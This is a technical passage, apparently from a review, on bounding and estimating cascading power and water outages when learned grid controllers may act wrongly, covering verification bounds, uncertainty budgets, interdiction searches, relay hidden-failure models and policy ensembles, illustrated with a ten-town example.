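β-CROWN and related methods answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a voltage can ever exceed its limit by more than 0.1. To find the worst case, Giraud and colleagues repeat the question with different thresholds, narrowing the gap each time. The search stops after 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones. Stopping early leaves a valid bound that may be far too high.

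On the 793-bus grid, the largest voltage violation that the voltage-predicting network produced in 5,000 test cases was 0.01 times the normal voltage, but the proven bound was 53 times the normal voltage. For generator power, the largest violation in testing was 0.75 units and the proven bound was 3,820 units. If a unit is the customary 100 MW, that bound is 382,000 MW, on a grid whose total demand is about 13,000 MW. The true worst case lies between the worst test result and the bound, and this range is too wide to be useful for estimating a cascade.

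Giraud and colleagues reduced the gap by computing CROWN bounds during training and penalising the network for its worst possible violation as well as for its errors on examples. The bound on voltage violations fell from 53 to 0.35, and the bound on generator power from 3,820 to 4.66 units. On the 57-bus grid they proved that no line would exceed its limit. Training the 793-bus network took 42% longer. They acknowledge that a voltage bound of 0.35 may still be too high for widespread use.

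Sasaki and colleagues report a similar benefit for controllers in closed loop. Verification with CORA took 412 seconds for a robot's ordinary navigation controller and 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states rather than single points. A modeller usually can't change the training but can ask the vendor about it, and the training method largely determines whether useful bounds are possible.

Narrowing the range of demand also helps, mainly for networks that output generator settings, whose bounds fell almost to zero as the range shrank. The bounds for networks that output voltages remained large even for very small ranges, because the formulas relating voltages to flows are nonlinear.

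These results apply only to ordinary operation, with no outages and no demand above its normal maximum. They also cover a single decision, so errors cannot compound. A modeller could use the same method to bound a policy's first action after a disruption, if the starting set describes the damaged grid.

### What a bound depends on

Every method in this section needs the network's weights and the rules and limits applied around the network. Gates and colleagues write the limits on a controller's output as two extra layers of the network, and the town's limits of 0 and 40 MW could be written the same way. Without the weights, the only bounds for the town are the equipment's limits, and that range includes both actions that would save the town and actions that would not. Bounds computed on a surrogate are guaranteed only for the surrogate. If the owner retrains the policy, the modeller has to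 repeat the calculation.

The equations of the physical system must also be right. The proof of a blackout in the town assumes that each line trips above 50 MW. If each line could carry 62 MW, perhaps because cold weather cools it, the lines would hold at every demand from 115 to 125 MW.

The result also depends on when the controller is assumed to act. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its safe range in time, but a fourth, immrax, found that it fails. Immrax treats the controller as responding continuously, whereas the others let it act every 0.05 seconds, as the problem specifies. The calculation can also include uncertainty about the plant. Gates and colleagues did this for the vehicles by letting the model's coefficients vary by 1%, which made the computed sets larger.

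The program that computes the bounds can be wrong. When Wang and colleagues tested seven tools in 2023, the sets that CORA computed for a 12-variable drone did not contain the simulated runs, so they were not valid bounds. Wang and colleagues were comparing rivals with their own tool, but a modeller can repeat the check by simulating a few hundred random runs from the starting set and confirming that they all stay inside the computed sets.

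Finally, the starting set has to contain the real event. If a modeller bounds the town's controller only for demand between 100 and 110 MW, the proof that the town is safe will be correct, but it will not apply if the substation fails and demand leaves that range. Widening the set makes it less likely that a real event falls outside it, but also makes a proof harder to obtain. Lin and colleagues analysed an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera, with a range of camera errors taken from test images. They could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway when the range covered 99.68% of the observed errors, but the same controller was no longer safe when the range covered 99.7%.

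## Using worst-case bounds in a multi-sector cascade estimate

When modellers carelessly combine worst-case bounds in a model of a whole region, the model predicts total collapse in every disruption, because every controller may take the worst action open to it. Planners have no use for such an estimate. How far this counts against bounds in general depends on what the modeller knows about the controllers.

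### Ten towns at once

Suppose ten towns each have the same two power lines, water tank and controller limits as the original town. A storm disables a substation near each town, and demand in each rises to 120 MW. Each controller must disconnect at least 20 MW. If it disconnects exactly 20 MW, its town loses no other power and keeps its water. If it disconnects less, the town loses all 120 MW and has no water for four hours.

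A modeller who knows only the equipment's limits knows that each controller will disconnect between 0 and 40 MW, so the region loses between 200 and 1,200 MW. The upper figure is all the electricity the ten towns use. The upper bound would also equal total demand at any other demand above 100 MW, because the equipment always allows a controller to disconnect nobody.

| What the modeller knows or assumes | Load lost (MW) | Hours without water, summed over towns |
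|---|---|---|
| Equipment limits only | 200 to 1,200 | 0 to 40 |
| Equipment limits, and at most two controllers misbehave | 200 to 400 | 0 to 8 |
| All towns run the original town's policy, analysed at 120 MW | 1,200 | 40 |
| All towns run that policy without its faulty second term | 200 | 0 |

The lines, the demand and the tripping rule are the same in every row, so the 1,000 MW width of the first range comes entirely from uncertainty about the controller. If all ten towns run the original policy, the result is 1,200 MW, and the more moderate-looking figure of 400 MW is too low by a factor of three.

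### How worst cases pile up

The first row combines the worst actions of all the controllers, which is legitimate as long as the modeller knows nothing that rules the combination out. Doing the same across sectors can produce combinations that cannot occur.

In Clavijo Mesa and colleagues' example of two infrastructures, a total failure of the second takes away 60% of the first, and a total failure of the first takes away 30% of the second. If a storm knocks out 10% of the second, and two teams work separately, each assuming that the other infrastructure has failed completely, they report losses of 60% for the first and 40% for the second. Solving the equations for both infrastructures together gives 7% and 12%.

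The worst case for each sector may also come from a different event. *Analyzing Infrastructure Interdependencies Using Network-Of-Networks Modeling* (2025) models the power grid, roads and hospitals of a real US city under a river flood, an attack on the roads and an attack on the grid. The event that cuts the most people off from a hospital need not be the one that leaves the most customers without electricity. If the two events differ, a planner who adds the two maxima is preparing for a combination of losses that occurs in none of the runs.

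Errors accumulate over time, as they did in the town's five-decision table. Simulating a controller that takes the most damaging action at every step does not give an upper bound, so it cannot replace sets. Bienstock (2010), in *Optimal adaptive control of cascading power grid failures*, argues that an action that stops a cascade at once may be far from optimal, because letting some lines fail first can lead to a better outcome. By the same reasoning, the most damaging action now is not always the first step of the worst sequence. Bienstock also represents growing uncertainty about later stages of a cascade without following every branch. A line whose flow is just below its limit fails with probability ½, and the band of flows that counts as "just below" can widen from one round to the next.

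Setting every controller to "failed" may not produce the worst case. Meyur simulated an attack on selected substations along one of the routes that bring power into Washington DC, and gave the relays hidden failures, which are defects that show only when a nearby fault exposes them. Raising the probability of these failures made the cascade smaller.

### What tighter sets can do

The most direct reply to the objection is to compute a smaller set of possible actions for each controller. For the ten towns, this reduces the range to a single value, but that value is 1,200 MW. A tighter set lowers the upper end of an estimate only if the controller behaves well.

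Some high bounds turn out to be mostly slack. When Giraud and colleagues added bounds to the training of their 793-bus network, the proven limit on generator-power violations fell by more than 99%, while the worst violation in testing barely changed. This suggests that most of the earlier limit was looseness in the calculation, although training with bounds produced a different network and nobody knows the true worst case of the original. Giraud and colleagues also note that an operator can clamp generator settings to their limits, so a large violation there matters less than one in a line flow, which nobody sets directly.

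Other high bounds describe violations that can actually occur. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, studied neural networks that imitate a simplified calculation of the cheapest generator settings, on grids of 9 to 300 buses. They encoded each network as a mixed-integer problem and solved it completely, so the worst case they report is exact. The exact worst violation of a generator or line limit was on average 6.7 times as large as the worst found in the 100,000 cases used for training and testing, and at most 32.7 times as large. On the 118-bus grid, which has a maximum demand of 4,242 MW, the largest line overload in those cases was 15.6 MW, while the true maximum was 510.8 MW. An analyst who relied on the sampled cases could have wrongly dismissed the true maximum as too pessimistic.

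Venzke and colleagues also used exact analysis to prove that no permitted demand could overload a line on the 57-bus grid. The worst inputs lay at the edges of the demand range. On three grids, trimming 8 percentage points off each end of that range cut every worst case to less than a fifth. This helps in ordinary operation, when engineers can train a network on a wider range than it will be used on. In a disruption, though, demand may move towards the edge of the training range or past it. Venzke and colleagues left out demand above 100% of the maximum because the optimisation often had no solution there without disconnecting customers. A cascade model has to cover those cases.

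### A budget for misbehaviour

Another reply is to limit how many things can go wrong together. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, two operations researchers, proposed this in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). Each uncertain quantity may lie anywhere in its own range, but at most Γ of them take their worst values at once, and the planner prepares for the most damaging choice of those Γ. Setting Γ to zero gives an ordinary forecast, and setting it to the number of uncertain quantities gives the full worst case. In the ten towns, each controller that misbehaves adds 100 MW to the loss:

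upper estimate = 200 + 100Γ MW

With Γ = 2, the result is 400 MW, assuming the other eight controllers disconnect exactly 20 MW each. If "behaving" means only that the lines hold, each of the eight may disconnect up to 40 MW, and the upper estimate rises to 560 MW. A budget therefore needs a definition of good behaviour as well as a value for Γ.

The size of the budget is hard to justify. Bertsimas and Sim proved that if n quantities vary independently and symmetrically about their expected values, the chance that a budget of Γ is too small is at most exp(−Γ²/2n). For ten quantities and Γ = 2 this limit is 82%, which guarantees little protection. Keeping the limit below 5% requires a budget of 8 for ten quantities, or 78 for 1,000. The real chance may be much lower than the limit, so a budget can be a good tool for a region with a thousand unrelated controllers.

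Because the towns' controllers are related, it makes more sense to count misbehaving policies than misbehaving controllers. If all ten towns run the same network and see the same demand, either no controller misbehaves or all ten do, so a budget of two controllers describes an event that cannot happen. If seven towns bought their controller from one vendor and three from another, a budget of one misbehaving policy gives 200 + 700 = 900 MW.

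Johnson and Dey (2021), in *A Scalable Lower Bound for the Worst-Case Relay Attack Problem*, make a similar distinction between physical attacks and cyberattacks. Small budgets are probably realistic for physical attacks, but hackers are not limited by physical resources and can reach parts of a grid that are far apart. In Ukraine in December 2015, attackers opened breakers remotely and cut off about 225,000 customers. A faulty policy installed in many places resembles a cyberattack. Johnson and Dey searched for the worst set of relays to disable on 16 grids with up to 6,468 buses, where one relay may control several components. Their budgets went up to 30% of the network, which was enough to shed all the load, so a worst-case estimate can give total collapse even when the budget is far smaller than the whole network.

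Plotting the estimate against the budget is more informative than defending one value. *Analysis of Cascading Failures Due to Dynamic Load-Altering Attacks* (2023) describes such a curve for a 39-bus grid in which an attacker controls a share of the demand at each node. The average cascade grew as that share rose from 10% to 60%, then levelled off. The exact budget hardly matters where the curve is flat, but where it is steep the estimate depends mostly on the assumed budget, and the planner ought to see that.

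A budget also assumes that the most damaging combination of controllers fails. *Analyzing Cascading Failures in Smart Grids under Random and Targeted Attacks* (2014) models a power network linked to a communication network. Removing 2,200 communication nodes in a targeted attack left no large connected part of the power network, but one survived when the same number were removed at random. Software faults aren't targeted, so the worst-case assumption may overstate the damage they cause. Assuming random failures may understate it, because a disruption tends to push neighbouring controllers out of their training range together.

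### Contracts between sectors

Contracts, an idea from software and systems engineering, address the piling up of worst cases between sectors. A contract pairs an assumption about a component's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs that holds whenever the assumption does. The people who model each sector prove its contract, and everyone else relies only on the guarantee. For one of the towns, the contracts might be:

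- **Power:** if demand is at most 110 MW and the demand sensor works, the lines hold and the pumps have electricity.
- **Water:** if the pumps are without electricity for at most six hours, nobody loses water.
- **Repair:** crews end any blackout within ten hours.

At 120 MW the assumption in the power contract is false, so the water modeller has to allow for a blackout. The repair contract still limits the blackout to ten hours, and with six hours' supply in the tank, the water interruption lasts at most four hours, whatever the controller does. If the crews could guarantee repairs within five hours, nobody would lose water even if all ten towns lost power. With contracts like these, a total collapse in one sector does not automatically cause one in the next.

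Contracts also suit learned controllers well, because the training range is a natural choice for the contract's assumption. Suppose demand reaches 120 MW in four of the ten towns and 108 MW in the other six. The equipment limits alone put the loss between 128 and 1,128 MW. The power contract guarantees that the lines hold in the six milder towns, so each of them loses at most the 40 MW that its controller can disconnect, and the upper bound falls to 720 MW. If the contract also guaranteed that the controller disconnects no more than necessary, the upper bound would fall to 528 MW. Proving the contract requires analysing the policy only between 60 and 110 MW, which is much easier than finding out how it behaves everywhere.

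Circular contracts are dangerous because they can all hold while the services they cover are down. The power controller may need a data link for its measurements, while the data link needs electricity. If both fail, each contract's assumption is false, so neither contract is broken. The usual remedy is to add time to the contracts. If the masts have two-hour batteries, the data link's guarantee covers the two hours after the power fails, and the modeller can step forward from a moment when both services were working. This doesn't help if the initial shock disables both.

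When interdependent services can be partially lost, each team can start with the other's worst case and keep revising its own estimate. For the two infrastructures, the estimated losses fall from 60% and 40% to 24% and 28% when each team uses the other's latest figure, then to 17% and 17%, and eventually to 7% and 12%. Every pair of figures is a valid upper bound, so the teams can stop at any point. This works because more damage to one infrastructure never helps the other. Meyur's result shows that power grids don't always have that property.

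### Probabilities given as a range

Planners often want a probability, and a modeller who can't defend a single value may be able to defend a range. Suppose the evidence shows that a controller of this kind misbehaves at 120 MW with a probability p between 0 and 20%. The expected loss is then 200 + 1,000p MW, which lies between 200 and 400 MW whether or not the ten controllers tend to misbehave together.

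The chance of losing all ten towns is at most about one in ten million if their controllers misbehave independently, but it could be as high as 20% if they share a policy. A modeller who doesn't know which is the case has to report a range of 0 to 20%. An average would not show this range, and emergency planners care most about all ten towns going dark at once.

A range of probabilities is only as reliable as the evidence for its lower and upper limits. With no evidence, the range is 0 to 100%, and the expected loss is again 200 to 1,200 MW.

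### Reporting both ends

The lower end of a range is also a finding, because it is the loss that would occur even if every controller were perfect. At a demand of 120 MW, the lines in each town can carry all but 20 MW of the load, so the region loses at least 200 MW. For a real grid, the modeller can calculate this minimum loss with a program that finds the smallest load operators would have to disconnect on the damaged network.

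The two bounds are enough to make a decision when both lead to the same choice. If officials would warn hospitals about any loss above 150 MW, a range of 200 to 1,200 MW is enough. The range is not enough to plan the use of emergency generators for the pumps of three towns, because between zero and ten towns may need one. The gap between the bounds also shows how much more information could help. Obtaining the policy from the vendor and running it once at 120 MW would remove all 1,000 MW of uncertainty.

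### The worst N-k outage

Grid planners already accept worst cases when they ask which outages to prepare for. In N-k interdiction, a program plays an imaginary attacker who removes k lines, and a second program plays the operators, who respond as well as the grid allows:

max over sets of k lines [ min over operator responses (load lost) ]

The result identifies lines to protect and is not treated as a forecast. The value of k shows how much bad luck the planner is allowing for. Dangerous combinations are common enough to justify the search. Eppstein and Hines (2012), in *A “Random Chemistry” Algorithm for Identifying Multiple Contingencies that Initiate Cascading Failure*, found 148,243 sets of two to five lines that start large cascades in a simulated network of 2,896 branches.

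The method assumes worst-case failures followed by an ideal response from operators. For the ten towns it gives 200 MW, because ideal operators would disconnect 20 MW in each. *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures* (Chio, Sundar and colleagues, 2026) partly relaxes the assumption of an ideal response. After the attacker chooses the lines, a response model works out which others trip automatically, and then the operators act. The simplest response model in the paper adjusts the generators, recalculates the flows and disconnects every overloaded line.

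On benchmark grids, the worst outage found this way caused 60.8% more load loss on average than the one found by the standard method, and 135.6% more under heavy load. The gap was widest when a single line was lost, at 161.5% in normal conditions, and shrank to 24.6% for eight lines. On a 240-bus grid with three lines removed, the standard search found a loss of 20,933 MW, or 14.5% of demand. The extended search changed one of the three lines and found a loss of 36,228 MW, or 25.1%.

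| Milder estimate | Harsher estimate | Harsher divided by milder | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outage, no automatic trips | Worst outage, overloaded lines trip | 1.6 in normal conditions, 2.4 under heavy load | Chio and colleagues |
| Trips from a simple overload rule | Trips from a simulation of generator dynamics | 1.1 | Chio and colleagues |
| Worst limit violation in 100,000 samples | Exact worst violation | 6.7 on average | Venzke and colleagues |

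These gaps are large, but none comes from assuming that everything fails. Even the harsher figures may be too low. Chio and colleagues used a faster heuristic search, which can miss the worst outage. Johnson and Dey sped up their search by ignoring the law that determines how power divides between lines, which gives the modelled operators more freedom than real ones have. Their result is therefore a lower limit on the worst case.

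A learned controller can be included in the response model. Chio and colleagues prove that any program can serve as the response model, provided that the initial outage alone determines which further lines it reports as tripped. A policy that always takes its most probable action can meet this condition, but one that draws its actions at random does not. With the original policy in the response model, the ten towns lose 1,200 MW. The extra step takes little time when the response model is simple, and the program handled grids of thousands of buses. A detailed response model takes far longer. Replacing the overload rule with a simulation of generator dynamics raised the time to find the worst single line from 3 to 107 seconds, and the worst pair from 4 minutes to almost 2 hours.

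Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Contingency Identification of Cascading Failures in Power Transmission Networks*, also include controllers in their search. Their program picks a line, varies how badly the initial event damages it, and looks for the damage that leaves the least power flowing at the end of the cascade. Meanwhile, simulated devices adjust the lines' electrical properties to relieve overloads. These devices follow a written formula, but a trained policy could replace it because the search only needs to run the cascade repeatedly. However, the search moves step by step towards a worse case and may stop at one that is not the worst.

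### Ranking components instead of predicting size

If the sizes of worst-case bounds are hard to believe, their ranking may still be useful. Planners could protect the components with the highest worst-case losses without relying on the megawatt figures. This works when the bounds are all loose by about the same proportion, which they often aren't.

If the bounds use only the equipment limits, each town's worst case is the loss of its whole demand. Ranking towns by these bounds only ranks them by demand, which requires no analysis of the controllers. Bounds on the trained network itself can be more informative. On Giraud and colleagues' 118-bus grid, after training with bounds, the proven worst-case violation was below 0.5% of capacity for over 70% of the generator limits but 10.83% for one generator, so an engineer could examine that generator first.

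Rankings also depend on how the model represents what happens after the initial outage. On average, only 49.6% of the lines chosen by the standard search also appeared among the initial outages in Chio and colleagues' extended search, and in 22% of cases the two searches had no line in common. Planners who had protected the lines from the standard search would have left about half of those from the extended search unprotected. Including a learned controller in the response model could change the list again.

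Rankings that take less computation have the same weakness. *Do topological models provide good information about vulnerability in electric power networks?* (2010) compares measures based on the network's shape with simulated blackouts. The measures followed similar trends on average, but agreed poorly in individual simulations. Removing ten nodes at random caused an average blackout of 20%, compared with 5% for removing the ten that carried the least traffic. According to *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026), many fast screening methods use rankings that aren't guaranteed to keep the most critical outages, and the problem gets worse when the grid is under stress.

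A modeller can test a ranking of components by producing it twice, once assuming every controller performs at its best and once using the worst-case bounds. Components near the top of both rankings deserve protection whatever the controllers do. Those near the top of only the second are there because of the controllers, and for them, analysing or replacing the policy may be cheaper than building another line.

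## Giving unknown misbehaviour a probability, as blackout models do for relays

The expected loss for the ten towns, 200 + 1,000p MW, depends on p, the probability that a controller misbehaves. Blackout modellers have long had the same problem with protection relays. Some relays have hidden failures, which are defects that have no effect until a disturbance. Modellers give each relay a small probability of tripping wrongly when a line near it fails, then simulate the cascade many times. With some changes, this method also works for learned controllers.

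### How a relay's defect stays hidden

*Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* (Phadke and Thorp, 1996) reports that relays played some part in 75% of the major North American disturbances between 1984 and 1988. Often a relay had an undetected defect, and a nearby fault, an overload or a reversed power flow exposed it. The relay then tripped when it shouldn't have and made the disturbance worse.

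Elizondo (2003), in *A Methodology to Assess and Rank the Effects of Hidden Failures*, explains directional comparison blocking, a common way to protect a transmission line. Suppose the line runs between substations A and B. The relay at B detects faults both on the line and a little way beyond A, and it cannot tell them apart. A fault detector at A therefore covers the stretch beyond A. When it detects a fault there, a transmitter sends a blocking signal to B, which keeps the breaker at B closed.

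If the fault detector at A never reacts, nothing changes on an ordinary day, because there is no fault to detect. But when a tree falls on a line just beyond A, the relay at B detects the fault, receives no blocking signal, and opens the breaker at B. The grid loses a healthy line as well as the faulty one, just when the remaining lines have to carry more.

Tamronglak (1994), in *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures*, introduced the term "region of vulnerability" for the area in which a fault exposes a particular defect. In this case, the region is the stretch beyond A where the relay at B can detect a fault, so its size depends on that relay's settings. A broken transmitter at A has the same region of vulnerability, because it also stops the blocking signal.

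A defect like this stays hidden because the faulty part is idle between disturbances. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (Barnes, Mate and Tabarez, 2021) points out that a different scheme sends its blocking signal continuously, so a broken channel is detected at once. The paper also describes a 1995 event in southern Idaho, in which a fault on one line caused a parallel line to trip wrongly. A third parallel line then overloaded and tripped, and frequency fell so far that several gigawatts of load had to be disconnected.

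### A cascade model with hidden failures

Chen, Thorp and Dobson (2005), in *Cascading dynamics and mitigation assessment in power system disturbances*, built hidden failures into a simulation of a whole grid. In each run, the program

1. trips a randomly chosen line and recomputes the flows with the DC approximation,
2. trips any line whose flow violates its limit,
3. if there is none, finds the exposed lines, which are all those that share a substation with the line that tripped last, and works out each one's probability of tripping wrongly,
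4. trips at most one of them, choosing the one with the higher probability if several might trip,
5. disconnects as few customers as possible to bring the flows back within their limits, once every three trips and whenever the grid splits into islands, and
6. repeats from the new flows until no more lines trip, then records the load lost.

An exposed line within its limit trips wrongly with probability p, which is 1% in the standard case. Above the limit, the probability rises linearly to 100% at 1.4 times the limit. A line can trip wrongly only the first time a cascade exposes it. An earlier version of the model used the same probability at every exposure, but a relay that did not trip wrongly the first time is more likely to be working properly.

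A program that follows these steps literally never uses the rising part of the curve, because it trips any line above its limit in step 2, before it considers hidden failures. A modeller who copies the method has to choose the loading at which an ordinary overload trips a line.

Wrong trips are so rare that most runs would end after one line. Chen and colleagues therefore raise the probabilities in the simulation and correct for this afterwards, a technique known as importance sampling. The estimated probability of a particular sequence of trips is

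(runs with that sequence / all runs) × (its real probability / its simulated probability)

Four independent wrong relay trips, each with a 1% probability, happen together about once in 100 million runs. If the simulation raises each probability to 20%, they happen together in about 16 of every 10,000 runs, and the modeller corrects for this by multiplying that frequency by (0.01/0.2)⁴, or about 6 in a million. The same correction works for rare errors by learned controllers.

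Chen and colleagues ran the model on grids with 118 and 179 buses. When line flows averaged 79% of their limits, the expected loss began to climb steeply, and large blackouts were much more likely than under an exponential distribution. Spare generating capacity of 20% or more made large blackouts much rarer. Reducing p from 2% to 0.5% also made them rarer, but the distribution kept its heavy tail. Adjusting generation and load after every trip, rather than after every fourth, reduced the expected loss by almost 60%.

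That last result matters most for learned controllers, because engineers want to use them to adjust generation and load. Chen and colleagues caution that their results are qualitative, since the model heavily simplifies relays and leaves out voltage problems.

They also estimated p by adjusting it until the frequency of simulated blackouts fell with size about as fast as that of real ones, which gave a value of around 1%. They checked this with a rough calculation. A major disturbance typically involves four or five unlikely relay failures, so its probability should be about p⁵. The western grid had about 150 disturbances in 16 years. If one could start in any cycle of the alternating current, 60 times a second, the probability per cycle is about 5 in a billion, whose fifth root is about 2%. With one opportunity per second instead of 60, the answer would be 5%, so the calculation gives only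 an order of magnitude.

### How often relays misoperate

NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, recorded 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 protection system operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6%, compared with 6.4% in 2020 (*State of Reliability*, 2025). Barnes and colleagues cite an older estimate of about 10%, and another estimate that relay misoperations cause 70% of N-2 contingencies. In the western grid the rate was 4.3% in the last quarter of 2025, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*.

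Even a probability based on thousands of cases varies by region and year. In 2024, regional misoperation rates ranged from 4.3% in Texas to 12.3% in the Northeast, where the rate had been 8.3% a year earlier. NERC attributes the rise partly to flooding, repeated misoperations of equipment awaiting repair, and a change in how one company reports misoperations. The number of operations also fell.

The 5.6% is the share of all relay operations that were misoperations, whereas the cascade model's p is the chance that an exposed relay trips wrongly. Suppose each fault causes one correct trip and exposes six other relays, each with a 1% chance of tripping wrongly. There are then 0.06 wrong trips for every correct one, so misoperations make up 0.06/1.06, or 5.7%, of all operations. A p of 1% is therefore compatible with NERC's count, though the match is only approximate because not every misoperation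 follows a nearby fault.

Estimating p from incident reports would produce a much larger error. Misoperations occurred in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC analysed in 2024, but this does not mean that a relay fails 57% of the time. A misoperation can turn a minor fault into an event large enough to report, so the faults that relays handled correctly are mostly missing from the list. Reports of accidents involving learned controllers will have the same bias.

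### Choosing the exposure, the error and its probability

Baldick, Chowdhury and colleagues, a task force on cascading failures, apply the idea of a hidden failure not only to relays but also to human operators, whose lack of training or poor procedures may show only when an event exposes them. To apply the idea to a policy, the modeller has to choose what counts as exposure, what the policy does wrong, and how likely that is.

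A relay is exposed when a neighbouring line trips, and a policy is exposed when it enters an unseen state, which in the towns happens when demand exceeds 110 MW. In a larger grid, the modeller can treat a policy as exposed when any input leaves its training range or when the grid loses a line that was never out during training.

A relay's hidden failure usually has one result, an unwanted trip, but a policy can go wrong in many ways. Sharma and Pursiainen's list of these, which includes failing to act and repeating an earlier response, is a reasonable place to start. At 120 MW, a controller that does nothing blacks out its town, while one that disconnects the maximum of 40 MW cuts off 20 MW more than necessary but keeps the pumps running. With a 5% chance of misbehaviour, the ten towns lose 250 MW on average if misbehaving controllers always do nothing, and 230 MW if they disconnect the maximum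 instead half the time.

The probability could come from tests on held-out outages. In de Jong and colleagues' experiment, the share of days lost was 4.7 percentage points higher for the graph network that had not trained on the two held-out outages than for the one that had, so 5% is a plausible starting value. However, each day contained two outages, so the extra risk per outage was about half that, and the grid had 14 substations. Modellers can also train several policies for the same task and measure how often they disagree.

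The probability could also rise with distance from the training range, as it does with loading for relays. Suppose it is 1% at a demand of 110 MW and rises linearly to 100% at 140 MW. At 120 MW it is 34%, and the ten towns lose 540 MW on average instead of 250 MW. The modeller can't tell from relay statistics which curve is right for a policy, so should run the cascade with several. Cascades may not always grow with the probability, since Meyur found smaller ones when relays had more hidden failures.

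The program should decide once per disruption, rather than at every decision, whether a policy misbehaves. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 120 decisions in a ten-hour disruption, so an independent 5% chance of misbehaving each time would give a 99.8% chance of misbehaving at least once. Chen and colleagues avoid this by letting each line trip wrongly only on its first exposure. Meyur's program picks the defective relays at random before the run starts and gives each one a wider range of conditions in which it trips. The rest of the run is deterministic, and Meyur repeats each scenario 20 times with new draws. This method fits a policy even better than Chen's, because a policy's flaw is also present before the disruption begins.

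In a grid model, the modeller can put the policy in step 5 of Chen and colleagues' procedure, where a program adjusts generation and load. When the policy is in a familiar state, the program makes the adjustment as before. When the policy is exposed, the program skips the adjustment with probability p, and overloaded lines keep tripping until the policy or an operator acts correctly.

### Ten towns with independent errors or a shared policy

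Suppose that each of the ten controllers has a 5% chance of doing nothing at 120 MW, and that otherwise it disconnects exactly 20 MW. The average loss is 200 + 1,000 × 0.05 = 250 MW. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one town goes dark is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If all ten towns run the same policy and see the same demand, the average is still 250 MW, but in 95% of events no town loses power and in 5% all ten do. The table gives the results for other probabilities.

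| Chance that a controller misbehaves | Average load lost (MW) | Independent errors: at least one town dark | Independent errors: four or more towns dark | Shared policy: all ten towns dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 210 | 10% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 5% | 250 | 40% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 20% | 400 | 89% | 12% | 20% |

A shared policy makes a blackout somewhere in the region much less likely but a large blackout much more likely, so whether it is worse depends on what the planner is preparing for. Suppose the region owns three emergency generators, each able to run one town's pumps, and each town's controller has a 5% chance of misbehaving. If the errors are independent, the region has too few generators in about one event in 1,000. With a shared policy, it has too few in one event in 20, which leaves seven towns without working pumps.

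If seven towns bought their controller from one vendor and three from another, and the two policies fail independently, exactly seven towns lose power in 4.75% of events, exactly three in another 4.75%, and all ten in 0.25%. The average loss is again 250 MW, so it can't be used to measure how much the second vendor helps.

Real controllers can fail together, when a flaw in the shared policy affects every copy, or separately, when a broken sensor affects one town. The modeller can represent this with two kinds of random draw, one for the shared policy and one for each controller. With a 4% chance of a shared flaw and a 1% chance of a local fault in each town, the average loss stays at about 250 MW. At least one town loses power in 13% of events, and all ten do in 4%.

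Fast cascade models can lose the information that controllers sharing a policy may fail together. *An Interaction Model for Simulation and Mitigation of Cascading Failures* (Qi, Sun and Mei, 2014) uses recorded or simulated cascades to estimate the probability that the failure of component i causes the failure of component j. It divides the number of times this happened by the number of times i failed. A simple program then uses these probabilities to generate many more cascades, much faster than the detailed simulation could. But the program assumes that each failure causes the others independently. If it were fitted to ten towns with a shared policy, it would get each town's blackout rate right but almost never produce a blackout in all ten at once.

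### Where the comparison with relays breaks down

A relay's region of vulnerability is usually limited to adjacent lines and substations, as Barnes and colleagues note, so one fault exposes only a few relays. A heatwave or storm can expose every controller in a region within the same hour.

Relay failures are not fully independent. Incorrect settings caused 41% of misoperations in the western grid in 2024, according to WECC, and an engineer may repeat a wrong setting in many relays. Barnes and colleagues describe a long-running debate about whether backup relays should come from different manufacturers. Many utilities used to mix manufacturers so that the relays would be less likely to fail together. Current advice favours identical relays, because mixed equipment takes more work to configure and therefore leads to more wrong settings. Relays from different manufacturers also often contain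 parts from the same suppliers.

The advice doesn't carry over to policies, because a second copy of the same network repeats the first one's error, whereas a second identical relay can protect against a random hardware fault in the first. Buying from two vendors helps only if their policies have different flaws, and policies trained on the same data in the same simulator may share the same ones.

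The probability also means something different for a learned policy than for a relay. For relays, a p of 1% is a frequency, meaning that roughly one exposure in a hundred leads to a wrong trip. The town's original policy fails at 120 MW every time, so for a single policy in a known state, a 5% chance of failure describes the modeller's uncertainty about which policy is installed. Running the network once would replace it with 0% or 100%. The probability is a frequency only across many different policies or disruptions.

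Nobody yet has the data to estimate such a frequency. The rate at which safety guards override the learned speed limits on Interstate 24 is not a substitute, because an override is not necessarily an error and the controllers set nearly all of those limits in ordinary traffic. To be 95% confident that p is below 5%, a grid company would need to see 59 independent exposures without a failure. Ten towns that run the same policy through the same storm count as roughly one independent exposure.

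Counting policy errors would require a reporting form like the one NERC uses for relays, with a record of every exposure, including those in which the policy acted correctly. NERC (2026) expects it to take a couple of years just to make the existing form's optional fields compulsory.

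## Running several trained policies to show what is uncertain

If nobody can query the installed policy, a modeller can train several policies that could each plausibly be the installed one, run them all through the simulation and count how many leave the town without power. Researchers call such a group a policy ensemble. With this method, the modeller doesn't have to guess the probability that the installed policy misbehaves, or use the probability for relays instead.

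An ensemble is meant to show epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge that more data could supply, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance in the system itself, such as tomorrow afternoon's wind. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that more data helps only if it comes from the right place. In Young's example, a hidden coin flip decides the answer in an unseen region but has no effect in the region that supplies the training data. Extra training examples never reveal the result of the flip, but a single observation from the unseen region does. Similarly, a million more records of demand between 60 and 110 MW would leave the policy's action at 120 MW as uncertain as before, while one query at 120 MW would settle it.

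### Why policies with equal scores act differently

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. In their simplest example, an epidemic, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1, but 30% of the population is infected at the peak under the first pair and 1.5% under the second.

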